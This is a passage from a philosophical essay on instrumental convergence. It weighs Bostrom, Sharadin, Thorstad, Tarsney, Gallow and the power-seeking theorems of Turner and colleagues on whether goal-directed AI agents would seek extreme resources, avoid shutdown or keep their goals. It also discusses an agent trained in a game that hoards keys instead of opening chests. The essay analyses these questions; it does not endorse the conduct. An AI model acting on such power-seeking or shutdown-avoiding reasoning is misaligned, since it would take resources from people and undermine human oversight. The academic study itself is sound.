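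Tarsney thinks the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but may not help us predict much. Without knowing what an agent wants, we can't always rank its options by how much power they offer. For example, if it has to choose between controlling a port and controlling a newspaper, we may not be able to say which would give it more power until we know its goal. Contrasting extreme with moderate resources assumes that we can make such a ranking. Tarsney argues that the claim about power is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. These are also the agents for which gaining extreme resources is a real option.

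### A little more rather than stopping

Neither Bostrom nor Sharadin considers whether an agent could reach extreme resources through a series of small comparisons, though Bostrom comes close. Suppose an agent with moderate resources can either stop or gain slightly more, and faces the same choice again each time it gains more. At every step, it might have a reason to gain a little more rather than stop. It could then end up with extreme resources without ever choosing between extreme resources and none, or even between extreme and moderate resources.

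Call the levels R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on up to Rₙ, where R₀ is moderate and Rₙ is extreme. Each step promotes the goal if

pr(G | stop at R₁) > pr(G | stop at R₀), pr(G | stop at R₂) > pr(G | stop at R₁), and so on.

But "greater than" is transitive. If every step raises the probability of success, the probability is higher at Rₙ than at R₀, so gaining extreme rather than moderate resources also promotes the goal. If the goal doesn't favour making that change all at once, a series of small steps can't give the agent a reason to make it. The gum buyer's chain of steps ends when it has a dollar, and the middle-class agent's ends before the gain that would make it rich.

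So the chain doesn't refute Sharadin's claim about easy and humble goals. The same is true if we use expected fit, which also gives each level a single number. An account that allows cycles, as with the three bets, would be different, because an agent that made every exchange could end up with something worse than it started with.

The chain shows a gap in the way Sharadin looks for danger. He looks for a case where the agent has a reason to gain extreme resources rather than take some particular alternative, and where having that reason is dangerous in itself. A reason to acquire one more power station rather than stop doesn't seem dangerous in itself. An agent that has such a reason at every step is as dangerous as one that sets out to take everything, but we could miss this if we judged each comparison separately.

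The risks and effort of gaining more resources might outweigh the benefits before an agent reaches extreme resources. Sharadin observes that trying to gain extreme resources is usually harder than trying to gain moderate ones, and can fail in more disastrous ways. Suppose an agent with moderate resources has a 0.50 chance of achieving its goal. The first step beyond that would add 0.20, the second 0.10, the third 0.05, the fourth 0.025 and so on, but the risks and effort of each step take away 0.03. The agent should take three steps and stop, since the fourth would take away more than it adds.

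If the cost also halves at each step, from 0.03 to 0.015 to 0.0075 and so on, every step is worth taking, however small the benefit becomes. This is essentially Bostrom's argument about the probes. He says the cost of acquiring resources would keep declining as technology improved, so an agent might continue indefinitely despite "steeply declining returns". His argument works only if the cost falls at least as fast as the benefit and the benefit never reaches zero. If the agent's goal is as easy as buying gum, and extra resources add nothing to its chances of success, even a very low cost is enough to make it stop.

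Humble goals with vague boundaries are harder to deal with. One more dollar never seems to turn a middle-class person into a rich one. Suppose an agent wants to be middle class but also slightly prefers having more money. It can argue that taking each extra dollar helps the second goal without harming the first. If it keeps doing this, it will become rich. A defender of expected fit can reply that some dollars must make the agent's life fit the first goal slightly less well, even if nobody can tell which ones. This explains what went wrong, but an agent that can't detect these small losses may still take the money.

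### Having a reason and acting on it

Even if a goal favours extreme resources, an agent with that goal might not pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that certain things would make a wide range of goals more likely to be achieved with the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. The first claim is about goals taken one at a time, but an agent can have many goals.

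Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. In contrastive terms, robbing the bank promotes some of his goals relative to staying at home, while staying at home promotes others. He has reasons for both, but his reasons for staying at home are much stronger.

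Thorstad also thinks the amount of power matters. Most people want to be paid, far fewer would harm others to become very rich, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. To show that an agent would cause a catastrophe, we have to show that it would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if it succeeded. He says an agent might do this if it cared far too little about disempowering people, or if it cared so much about some further goal that what it could realistically gain would outweigh the harm.

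Thorstad finds the informal case for expecting such agents unconvincing. As part of his reply, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research into a cure for cancer. It refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a system can understand what is wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it were acting on its own and had something to gain.

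Sharadin also separates having a reason from acting on it. He asks only whether dangerous instrumental reasons exist, though he suspects that any such reasons are extremely weak. He adds that agents may also have strong reasons to gain moderate resources, so we still need to know what their reasons support on balance.

On his own view, however, those strong reasons may not count against gaining extreme resources. Suppose an agent's chance of achieving its only goal is 0 with no resources, 0.90 with moderate resources and 0.91 with extreme ones. It has a strong reason to gain moderate resources rather than none, since the difference is 0.90, and a much weaker reason to gain extreme rather than moderate resources, since the difference is only 0.01. But the strong reason doesn't count against the weak one, because it is a reason to avoid having nothing, and the agent would avoid that with extreme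 resources too. If these chances already allow for the costs and risks of acquiring the resources, the agent should choose the extreme ones.

A weak reason is therefore reassuring only if the agent has other reasons against acting on it. Thorstad has plenty of reasons not to rob a bank, but Bostrom's examples are agents that care about nothing except sand or pi. A tie is little safeguard either, because an agent whose only goal is served equally well by extreme and moderate resources has no reason to take more but also no reason to stop. Even a slight concern for the people who would lose out would break the tie in favour of stopping, but it might not stop the agent that could raise its chance of success from 0.90 to 0.91.

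## Is having more always a little better, even for a modest goal?

The gum example depends on the two probabilities being exactly equal. Sharadin says he is "just as likely" to get his stick of gum with $1 as with $1 million, but on a contrastive account even a tiny difference in probability is enough for promotion. If $1 gives him a 0.99 chance and $1 million gives him a 0.9901 chance, having the million rather than the dollar promotes his goal.

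Such a difference might arise because the price has gone up to $1.10, or because the shop has closed early and a millionaire could pay the owner to reopen it. Sharadin makes such mishaps as unlikely as he can by specifying the corner shop and "right now". If he just wanted some gum this week, the extra money would protect him against many more mishaps.

If a fortune nearly always helps a little with easy goals, those goals no longer count against the claim that extreme rather than moderate resources would promote almost any goal. Humble goals still count against it, because great resources defeat them.

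### Ten paperclips and a remaining doubt

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that giving a machine a limited goal wouldn't limit its demand for resources. He imagines a machine with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it still can't rule out that it hallucinated them or has false memories, so continuing to work and build may serve its goal better than stopping. A reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 12*, gives a version in which the machine's only goal is to make ten paperclips. After it has apparently made them, trying to become more certain that there are ten is always more valuable than doing nothing.

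The machine's goal, though, is for there to be ten paperclips, not for it to be certain that there are. Checking serves the goal only if the machine might find a mistake and correct it. Suppose the probability that it has made ten paperclips is 0.999, and each round of checks finds and corrects nine out of ten of the remaining mistakes. The probability of success then rises to 0.9999 after one round and 0.99999 after two. Every round adds something, so a machine with no other goal has a reason to carry out each one if checking has no downside. But all the rounds together can't add more than 0.001, the initial probability of failure.

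These checks never raise false alarms, which is unrealistic. Allowing for false alarms wouldn't make checking harmful in expectation, because a machine that wants exactly ten paperclips can ignore an alarm rather than respond by making an eleventh. Tarsney explains that free information doesn't reduce an agent's options, since the agent can still do whatever it could have done without the information. He relates this to Good's theorem, which says that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

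However, information that does no harm may also do no good. Suppose the only possible mistake is a missing paperclip, which has a probability of 0.001. A check detects a missing paperclip 90% of the time, but also reports one in 1% of the cases where there are already ten. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then:

(0.001 × 0.90) ÷ ((0.001 × 0.90) + (0.999 × 0.01)) ≈ 0.08

If the machine responded to an alarm by making another paperclip, it would usually end up with eleven. It does better to ignore the alarm, so running this check rather than stopping doesn't promote its goal. But if two independent checks of this kind both indicate a missing paperclip, the probability that one is missing rises to about 0.89, and the machine should make another. Running both checks and acting only when both alarms go off raises its probability of success from 0.999 to about 0.9997. This supports Bostrom's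 case, because a machine with more resources can run more and better checks.

Bostrom's appeal to false memories is less convincing. The machine might suspect that something has corrupted its memory and would also corrupt every later check. More checks won't reduce that doubt, so it is the same whether the machine continues or stops, and makes no difference to the comparison. For Bostrom's argument to work, some doubt must always remain, and more resources must be able to reduce it.

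They are more likely to do so when the task is hard. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of a superintelligent theorem prover that turns the Earth into computing resources to maximize its chance of proving a conjecture. Any extra time, physical security or computing power slightly increases that chance. The goal is bounded, because a single proof would achieve it, but it is harder than buying gum because the prover may not know in advance how much computing a proof will take.

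### Having resources and pursuing them

So far the comparison has been between *having* extreme resources and having moderate ones. Sharadin points out that an agent's reasons concern what it does, and that it usually has to do something to get resources. He would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. The pursuit can be hard, and a failed attempt can do great damage.

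This also limits what follows from the result that extra options can't make an agent's best option worse. The result applies if someone gives the agent a fortune. But an agent that tries to seize one and fails may lose the moderate resources it already had. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, the value of resources depends partly on what it takes to obtain and use them.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. An agent with a modest goal has a 0.990 chance of achieving it with moderate resources and a 0.999 chance with extreme resources. If it tries to gain extreme resources and fails, its chance falls to 0.900. Let s be the probability that the attempt succeeds. Then:

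pr(G | pursue extreme resources) = 0.999s + 0.900(1 − s) = 0.900 + 0.099s

This is greater than 0.990 only if s is greater than 0.090 ÷ 0.099, or about 0.91. Success would add only 0.009, while failure would subtract 0.090, ten times as much, so the agent needs odds of success better than ten to one.

Sharadin's distinction therefore does a lot to explain why someone who wants gum doesn't first try to become a millionaire. But there are two reasons to be careful about applying it to Bostrom's machines. The first is that s depends on how capable the agent is. Bostrom is mainly concerned with agents that have mature technology and no serious rivals, and their chance of gaining extreme resources might well be higher than 91%.

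The second is that how much a failed attempt damages the agent's goal depends on when the agent makes it. The machine in Bostrom's story has apparently finished its task. If its goal was simply to *make* ten paperclips, and it did, nothing that happens later can change that. A failed attempt to gain extreme resources might then leave its chance of success at 0.990, so any chance of gaining them would make the attempt worthwhile. If the goal is for the ten paperclips to *continue existing*, failure is riskier, since people might destroy the paperclips while stopping the machine. So the difficulty of pursuing extreme resources is a stronger reason against trying before an agent has achieved its modest goal than afterwards.

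### Goals that are never finished

To deal with open-ended goals, Sharadin introduces the distinction between having resources and pursuing them. He notes that Bostrom largely ignores easy and humble goals and uses examples such as calculating the decimals of pi. An agent with that goal could apparently always use more resources, for example to build larger data centres to store the digits or to research superconductors that would make its computers more efficient.

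Sharadin first replies that Bostrom would still have to show that such goals are common. He also replies that extreme resources may be more useful to *have* for an open-ended goal without being better to *pursue*.

Testing the second reply requires a measure of success. We can't use the probability of achieving the goal if the goal is to calculate *every* digit of pi, because there are infinitely many digits and that probability is always 0. With expected fit, the probability-weighted average of how well the possible outcomes match the goal, we can give the agent credit for the digits it does calculate.

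Suppose, again inventing the numbers, that the outcome has a fit of 0.3 with moderate resources, 0.9 with extreme resources and 0 after a failed attempt to gain them. The expected fit of the attempt is:

EF(pursue extreme resources) = 0.9s + 0 × (1 − s) = 0.9s

This is greater than 0.3 if s is greater than one third. Failure now leaves the agent with nothing, yet this agent needs much less confidence than the one with the modest goal. The table shows how much difference it makes in each example to pursue extreme rather than moderate resources.

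| Chance that the attempt succeeds | Modest goal: change in probability of success | Open-ended goal: change in expected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.070 | −0.120 |
| 0.40 | −0.050 | +0.060 |
| 0.80 | −0.011 | +0.420 |
| 0.95 | +0.004 | +0.555 |
| 1 | +0.009 | +0.600 |

Sharadin is right that "more is better" doesn't imply "pursuing more is better", since an agent with only a 20% chance of succeeding shouldn't try in either example. But the table casts doubt on his conclusion that the results for open-ended goals are largely the same as for the others. With an 80% chance of success, the attempt would slightly set back the modest goal but greatly promote the open-ended one, so it makes sense to take a much larger risk when there is still a lot to gain.

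The numbers for the open-ended goal also depend on how we measure fit. Fit can't exceed 1, so if an agent can always calculate more digits, each further batch must eventually add less and less. One measure with this property is:

F = n ÷ (n + N)

where n is the number of digits the agent calculates and N is the number that would give a fit of one half. An agent needs 9N digits to reach 0.9, 99N to reach 0.99 and 999N to reach 0.999. Now suppose its present resources are enough for 99N digits, extreme resources would be enough for 999N, and a failed attempt would leave it with enough for only 9N. Its three scores are then 0.990, 0.999 and 0.900, exactly as in the example of the modest goal. The agent has a goal that it can never finish, but it shouldn't try to get more unless its chance of succeeding is above about 0.91.

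Suppose the agent wants to calculate as many digits as possible, and there is some largest number of digits it could ever calculate with everything within its reach. If we instead measure fit as the share of that number it calculates, twice as many digits are always twice as good. If the agent's moderate resources are enough for only a billionth of the maximum, it should risk all of them for any chance better than one in a billion of reaching the maximum. The goal "calculate the decimals of pi" doesn't determine which of these measures to use. That depends on how much the agent cares about having more digits when it already has a great many, which Bostrom's examples don't specify.

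### The argument from fit

When Sharadin argues that having extreme resources fits a goal no better unless the goal involves having them, he isn't testing the account that he and Dellsén defend. The account he tests says:

φ promotes G if and only if the world where the agent does φ fits G better than the actual world did before.

This definition involves neither probabilities nor a contrasting act. Sharadin applies it to Sia, an agent who wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach. Counting each grain promotes her goal. He then asks us to order possible worlds by how many resources Sia has, and sees no reason to think the worlds where she has the most fit her goal best.

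Whether this is right depends on what we include in a world. If a world includes everything that happens in it, Sia may count 90% of the beach in the world where she gains a fleet of sand-counting machines, and 30% in the world where she has only a bucket. The first world then fits her goal better, even though her goal doesn't mention machines.

Sharadin's argument works only if we compare her situation immediately before and after she gets the machines, when she hasn't yet counted another grain. But then the argument also applies to ordinary means. A traveller who wants to see her sister is no nearer to her just after buying a train ticket, so buying it wouldn't promote her goal. Playing the first measure of a sonata would still promote playing the sonata, because it is part of what the player wants to do. Most resources are useful because of what they later cause, which a comparison made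 immediately after the act will nearly always leave out.

Sharadin anticipates the reply that resources could make a complete count more likely. He answers that this returns to probabilism, and so to a contrastive account on which he thinks Bostrom's argument fails. He also says that the same criticisms apply to the fit account that includes contrasts and probabilities, which he considers better than the simpler version. They do apply if the goal is humble. But if Sia's scores are like the pi calculator's, acting to gain extreme rather than moderate resources promotes her goal whenever her chance of success is above one third. So Sharadin and Dellsén's own account doesn't support the general claim that extreme resources promote only goals that involve having them.

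### How much would such a reason weigh?

Even if residual doubt nearly always gives agents a reason to want more, that reason may be too weak to worry about. Sharadin's companion paper, *How Strong Are The Instrumental Reasons to Destroy Humanity?* (2024), argues that any dangerous convergent reasons are probably very weak, and perhaps as weak as a reason can be.

The simplest measure of promotion is the difference in expected fit. On this measure, the modest goal in the example gives the agent a very weak reason to pursue extreme rather than moderate resources, because doing so promotes the goal by at most 0.009. But it is hard to see how a reason could be as weak as possible on this measure, since any positive difference could be smaller. In the paperclip example, each round of checks adds a tenth as much as the one before, so no round adds the least possible amount.

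A small difference in probability doesn't always make a reason weak either. Philosophers distinguish reasons from what makes them stronger or weaker, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* calls amplifiers and attenuators. A small gain in probability is like an attenuator, but how much the agent cares about the goal also matters. Reducing the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1% matters very little if the goal is to get a stick of gum, but a great deal if it is to prevent a reactor accident.

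What the agent does also depends on its other reasons. Suppose that gaining extreme resources is certain to work and certain to harm people, and that the agent cares to some extent about not harming them. Let V be the value it places on achieving its goal and H the value it places on avoiding the harm. It should hold back if:

H > 0.009V for the modest goal

H > 0.6V for the open-ended goal, if V is the value of a perfect fit and half the fit is worth half as much

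The agent with the modest goal will therefore leave people alone even if it cares only roughly a hundredth as much about them as about its goal, while the agent with the open-ended goal will do so only if it cares more than half as much. Both agents have a reason to gain extreme resources, but the practical difference between them is large.

The difference also matters for Thorstad's two ways an agent might be dangerous, which are caring far too little about disempowering people ("catastrophic underweighting") and caring far too much about something else ("rapid swamping"). A modest goal isn't very likely to cause swamping once the agent has moderate resources, because little of the goal remains to be gained. For the 0.009 to outweigh the harm, V would have to be more than 111 times as large as H. When the ratio is that extreme, it is hard to say whether the agent cares too much about its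 paperclips or too little about people.

If the agent doesn't care about people at all, H is 0, and only the costs and risks to its own goal give it a reason to stop. Sharadin's distinction between having and pursuing resources therefore matters most for the agents that Bostrom fears, though those agents may be the most able to overcome the difficulties.

### Agents that gather more than they need

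An experiment might seem a better way to settle the question. We could give an agent a bounded task and access to more resources than the task requires, then see whether it takes the extra.

Thorstad describes a result of roughly this kind from Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022), who trained an agent to open chests with keys. When later placed in an environment with plenty of keys, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests. Someone who saw only the growing pile of keys might conclude that the goal of opening chests gives an agent a reason to stock up, perhaps in case it loses a key.

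But the agent wasn't opening the chests. According to Thorstad, it had developed a goal of collecting keys during training, alongside the goal of opening chests. If so, it valued the keys for their own sake, and its behaviour is no evidence that spare keys promote opening chests. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, which he says was far from the best model available, about the strategy of collecting keys without opening chests. It answered that hoarding unused keys would be counterproductive, because the game rewards opened chests. So one system can correctly identify what serves a goal, while another system trained on a similar task gathers things that don't serve it.

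The same problem arises whenever we observe an agent exceeding the bounds of a task. The agent may have judged that the extra resources would make success slightly more likely, but it may also have acquired a different goal, misunderstood the task or repeated something that worked in training. Even in the first case, it could be wrong about the probabilities. Its behaviour helps us predict what it will do, which may be what we most need to know for safety, but we can't infer its reasons from that behaviour.

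An experiment could separate some of these explanations by changing what the surplus is good for. An agent that collects spare keys because a key might break should collect fewer when the keys are unbreakable. If taking a spare risks losing the first key, that agent should take the spare only when the protection is worth the risk. An agent that wants keys for their own sake would have no reason to stop collecting unbreakable ones, and might accept a much greater risk to get a spare.

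## How often would a randomly chosen goal favour more resources or power?

Sharadin thinks Bostrom has to tell us how many possible goals favour extreme resources over moderate ones. One way to estimate this is to treat an unknown goal as a random draw. We describe the agent's options, choose a probability distribution over goals, and work out how likely a goal is to favour each option. The estimate is contrastive because how likely a goal is to favour an option depends on what the other options are.

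Suppose an agent has to go left or right. Going left leads to outcome a, while going right lets it choose between b and c. If all rankings of the three outcomes are equally likely, its favourite is on the right two times out of three. So it will probably go right, although we know nothing about what it wants. Most results in this literature depend on this kind of counting, and researchers mostly disagree about what to count.

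### Rearranging the rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the best-known theorems of this sort. It studies agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each. The power of a state is roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible assignments of rewards. Suppose the reward in each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. If it can settle in whichever of two states it prefers, it averages 2/3, and with three states it averages 3/4.

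Turner and colleagues work out what is true of "most" goals by taking a set of rewards and rearranging them among the states in every possible way. For example, suppose an agent can end up in any of three states, one of which is being shut down, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. Only two of the six arrangements put the highest reward on shutdown, and the other four favour staying switched on. They prove that, in many environments, agents that maximise their average reward tend to avoid shutdown for this reason. They conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

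Their formal definition of power-seeking is contrastive. One act seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. The definition doesn't classify single acts as power-seeking.

An option that leads to more power can still be worse for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes an environment in which one act leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first act is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. This can happen because power is an average, so it depends on how much each goal gains as well as on how many goals gain. If one goal gains ten units from an option and two other goals each lose one, the option raises the average even though it is worse for most of the goals.

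### Gallow's random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew only that it was rational. He gives each possible world a number for how well it would satisfy the agent's desires, and draws these numbers at random under three conditions:

- we expect every world to satisfy the agent equally well, on average;
- a world is as likely to score a given amount above that average as the same amount below it;
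- learning how well some worlds satisfy the agent tells us nothing about the others.

The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, calculated from these scores in the same way as expected fit.

Gallow proves that if two acts have different expected consequences, an agent with a randomly chosen goal is as likely to prefer one as the other. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of scores. Each score is as likely to fall a given amount above average as the same amount below it, so the sum is as likely to be positive as negative. If seizing a continent and buying a stick of gum each leave nothing to decide afterwards, such an agent is as likely to prefer seizing the continent as buying the gum.

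With three or more acts, the odds need not be equal. Gallow shows that if the scores also come from a single bell curve, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. When an act could lead to many worlds, their good and bad scores tend to cancel out, so its expected utility is rarely very high or very low. An act with one certain result is more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst.

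This bias can be quite small. In Gallow's illustration, the agent's probabilities of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%. We would get these figures if one act had a single possible result, another had two equally likely results and the last had four. If an agent has n acts available, and cares about which one it performs or about what each leads to, it chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts.

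Gaining resources doesn't obviously leave less to chance. Gallow thinks that an agent that improves its own mind may leave more to chance, since it can't foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer.

### Choices that lead to more choices

Bostrom's argument is mostly about acts that put an agent in a better position later, so one-off choices are a poor test of it. Gallow also considers choices made in sequence. In one example, the agent is offered one prize each day and either takes it, which ends the game, or waits for the next.

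Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make a sequence of choices. A "resolute" agent picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and works backwards. If there are ten prizes and their scores come from one bell curve, a resolute agent waits on the first day with a probability of 9/10, because nine of its ten plans involve waiting. A sophisticated agent waits with the same probability, because it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. Gallow concludes that both kinds of agent tend to favour options that leave them more choices later, though the size of the effect can differ between them.

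He finds a similar bias towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose the agent will later choose between a and b, but if it changes its desires now, it is certain to choose a. Keeping its desires leaves two worlds open and changing them leaves only one, so a random agent keeps them with probability 2/3 if all the scores come from the same distribution. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. Even if abandoning a goal isn't irrational in this way, keeping the goal rather than dropping it can still promote it.

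A tendency to keep options open can be bad for survival. Gallow imagines that an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of its plans start with a round of roulette, so an agent with a randomly chosen goal will probably play.

Gallow thinks these biases give Bostrom's argument very little support. Removing people might leave an agent with fewer choices, because other people's decisions keep forcing it to make new ones. A plan to remove them might also leave a lot to chance, since it would depend on how they responded. And an act can be more likely than its alternatives without being likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but we still shouldn't expect them to pick 500,000,000.

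A reader of an early draft by Gallow objected that none of his examples includes an act like gaining resources or building technology, which would give an agent more control over everything it did later. The reader expected most random agents to perform such acts early on if the model allowed them. Gallow answered that two biases would have opposite effects. An agent would be more likely to choose to gain power because doing so leads to more plans, but less likely because those plans leave more to chance. He didn't know which bias would be stronger.

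This is hard to say because the answer depends on how uncertain the outcome of each plan is. Suppose an agent has two plans available with moderate resources and three others with extreme resources. If every plan is sure to lead to one particular world, there is a 3/5 probability that the best plan is one of the three, so the agent will probably choose extreme resources. Now suppose each of the three plans could instead lead to so many different worlds that its expected utility is always close to average. The agent then chooses extreme resources only if both moderate-resource plans are below average, which has a probability of 1/4.

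But the scores cancel out only because Gallow makes them independent. Another reader of the draft thought this unnatural, since we would expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. If an agent wants digits of pi, every world in which it has a vast number of computers might contain more digits than any world in which it has only one. It wouldn't matter that the agent couldn't predict which of those worlds it would get. The objection seems right on this point, and it supports Bostrom.

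### Three kinds of convergence

Tarsney looks for a version of the convergence thesis that does hold. He considers an agent that chooses between branches of a decision tree, and he assumes very little about what it wants: exchanging the utilities of two outcomes doesn't make a set of utilities any more or less likely, no range of possible utilities has a probability of zero, and the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. When two branches are equally good, the agent chooses between them at random.

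Suppose we have a way of ranking branches, such as by how much power they give the agent. Tarsney defines three kinds of convergence by what happens when a random agent chooses between two branches, one ranked above the other:

- **Weak convergence:** the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher branch as the lower one.
- **Strict convergence:** it is more likely to choose the higher branch.
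- **Absolute convergence:** it chooses the higher branch with probability 1.

In each case, this must hold for every probability distribution over goals that meets his conditions.

The results depend on what it means for one branch to give more power than another. Each branch offers a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. Tarsney compares these sets in four ways.

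| A branch gives more power than another if | Convergence |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery that the other does, and more | Strict |
| It offers every lottery that the other does, and can shift each one slightly in every direction | Absolute |
| It would offer every lottery that the other does, and more, if we relabelled the outcomes | Weak |
| It would meet the condition for absolute convergence if we relabelled the outcomes | Strict |

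One of Tarsney's trees shows why relabelling weakens the result. The agent can go up, which gives it a fixed lottery, or down, which lets it choose between two lotteries.

| Option | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the labels a and b, "up" becomes the first lottery on the lower branch. Going down therefore gives the agent more power in this sense, since it also offers the second lottery. To see whether a random agent is more likely to go down, write u(a), u(b) and u(c) for the utilities of the outcomes and subtract the expected utility of each lower lottery from that of going up:

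EU(up) − EU(first) = (1/2 − 1/3)u(a) + (1/3 − 1/2)u(b) = (u(a) − u(b)) ÷ 6

EU(up) − EU(second) = (1/2 − 1/6)u(a) + (1/3 − 2/3)u(b) = (u(a) − u(b)) ÷ 3

The chance of c is the same everywhere, so u(c) cancels out. If the agent prefers a to b, both differences are positive and it goes up; if it prefers b to a, both are negative and it goes down. Each preference is equally likely, so the agent goes down exactly half the time. The extra lottery benefits agents that would have gone down anyway, but doesn't lead any others to go down.

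### When power can't be ranked

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of *all* possible branches can be convergent, even if we require only weak convergence for ties and strict convergence otherwise. Suppose there are three outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving a 1/2 chance of each of the other two. Another branch lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving a 1/5 chance of each of the other two.

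| What the agent wants | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes are worth 1, the other 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the best chance of the one good outcome. Predicting which branch a random agent will choose requires knowing how common each type is, which Tarsney's conditions do not determine.

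Gallow's conditions settle some of these cases, but only on the assumption that scores are as likely to be far above average as far below it. Suppose instead that each world has a one in ten chance of giving the agent what it wants and is otherwise worthless. One act is sure to lead to a particular world, and another leads to either of two different worlds with equal probability. The first act is better with probability 0.10 × 0.99, or about 10%, and the second is better with probability 0.90 × 0.19, or about 17%. So Gallow's even odds don't hold for agents with goals that most worlds would fail to satisfy.

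Tarsney and Gallow also disagree about survival. Tarsney argues that, with a little idealisation, a surviving agent could do nothing and bring about whatever would have happened if it had been destroyed. Survival then offers every lottery that destruction does, and usually more. But Gallow allows the agent to care about how an outcome comes about, so a world where it survives and does nothing is different from a world where it dies. On Gallow's approach, two acts never lead to the same world, and one branch can't include the lotteries of another.

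If someone has one of Sharadin's easy goals, such as only wanting gum, a world in which she has gum and a dollar is just as good for her as one in which she has gum and a million dollars. Gallow would draw the scores of these two worlds separately, and the probability that they match exactly is 0. So his model can't be used to estimate how common easy goals are. Tarsney's model can include them, but how many depends on whether we treat gum with a fortune and gum without one as a single outcome.

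### Choosing more without a reason to

An agent with a randomly chosen goal can be likely to choose extreme resources even if most of its possible goals give it no reason to. Suppose moderate resources let the agent bring about a or b, and extreme resources also let it bring about c. If its favourite is c, it has a reason to gain extreme rather than moderate resources. If its favourite is a or b, the two levels of resources are equally good, and Tarsney's agent chooses between them at random. It therefore chooses extreme resources with probability 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3, although choosing them over moderate resources promotes only one of its three possible goals.

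The table gives two more examples. All three assume that every order of preference is equally likely and that the agent never values two outcomes equally.

| Outcomes within reach with moderate resources | Outcomes within reach with extreme resources | Share of goals that favour extreme | Share that favour moderate | Chance of choosing extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a, b, c | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
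| Nine outcomes | The same nine and one more | 1/10 | 0 | 11/20 |
| a, b | a, c, d | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/8 |

In the last example, b is like belonging to the middle class, since extreme resources make it impossible. In the second example, nine goals in ten are easy, yet the agent still chooses extreme resources more than half the time. Strict convergence therefore supports Sharadin's claim about reasons better than it first appears to, because it can hold however small the share of goals that favour more power. But it also supports the worry that ties offer no protection, since nearly half of these agents take extreme resources without a reason to.

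Absolute convergence is much harder for Sharadin to accommodate. Suppose that, with moderate resources, the agent can give any one of three outcomes a 0.98 chance and each of the others a 0.01 chance. Extreme resources change these figures to 0.99 and 0.005. Every agent that cares which outcome it gets will then prefer extreme resources, even if moderate resources already serve its goals very well. This is the familiar idea that having more always helps a little, and Tarsney's theorem shows that the preference holds without exception if extreme resources help in this way.

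The theorem doesn't establish that real resources work like this. Tarsney says that treating money, energy or computing power as useful for *any* end takes quite a bit of idealisation, and a humble goal is enough to violate the condition. He also thinks that one real option rarely gives an agent strictly more power than another option would, because most choices make some things possible and rule out others.

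No expected-utility maximiser could do better than to have absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. But Tarsney adds that an agent might not seek such power if its prospects were already very good, or if seeking it had very large downsides. Agents with easy goals and moderate resources already have very good prospects. In a world with many powerful agents, where none can get near absolute power, the theorems may be of little use in predicting what any of them will do.

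### Some power or a catastrophic amount

Even an agent that would certainly choose extreme resources if it could get them without risk may accept little risk to get them. If the resources would raise its chance of getting the outcome it wants from 0.98 to 0.99, it should accept only about a 1% risk of ending up with nothing. If they would raise that chance from one in three to 0.99, it should accept any risk below about 66%.

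Thorstad argues that the theorem about optimal policies doesn't show what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent gains power when it is better placed to achieve a range of goals, which could include saving whales or drinking green tea.

Power in Tarsney's sense needn't be taken from anyone else either. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. He does think power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but his theorems don't show how much an agent would take from others.

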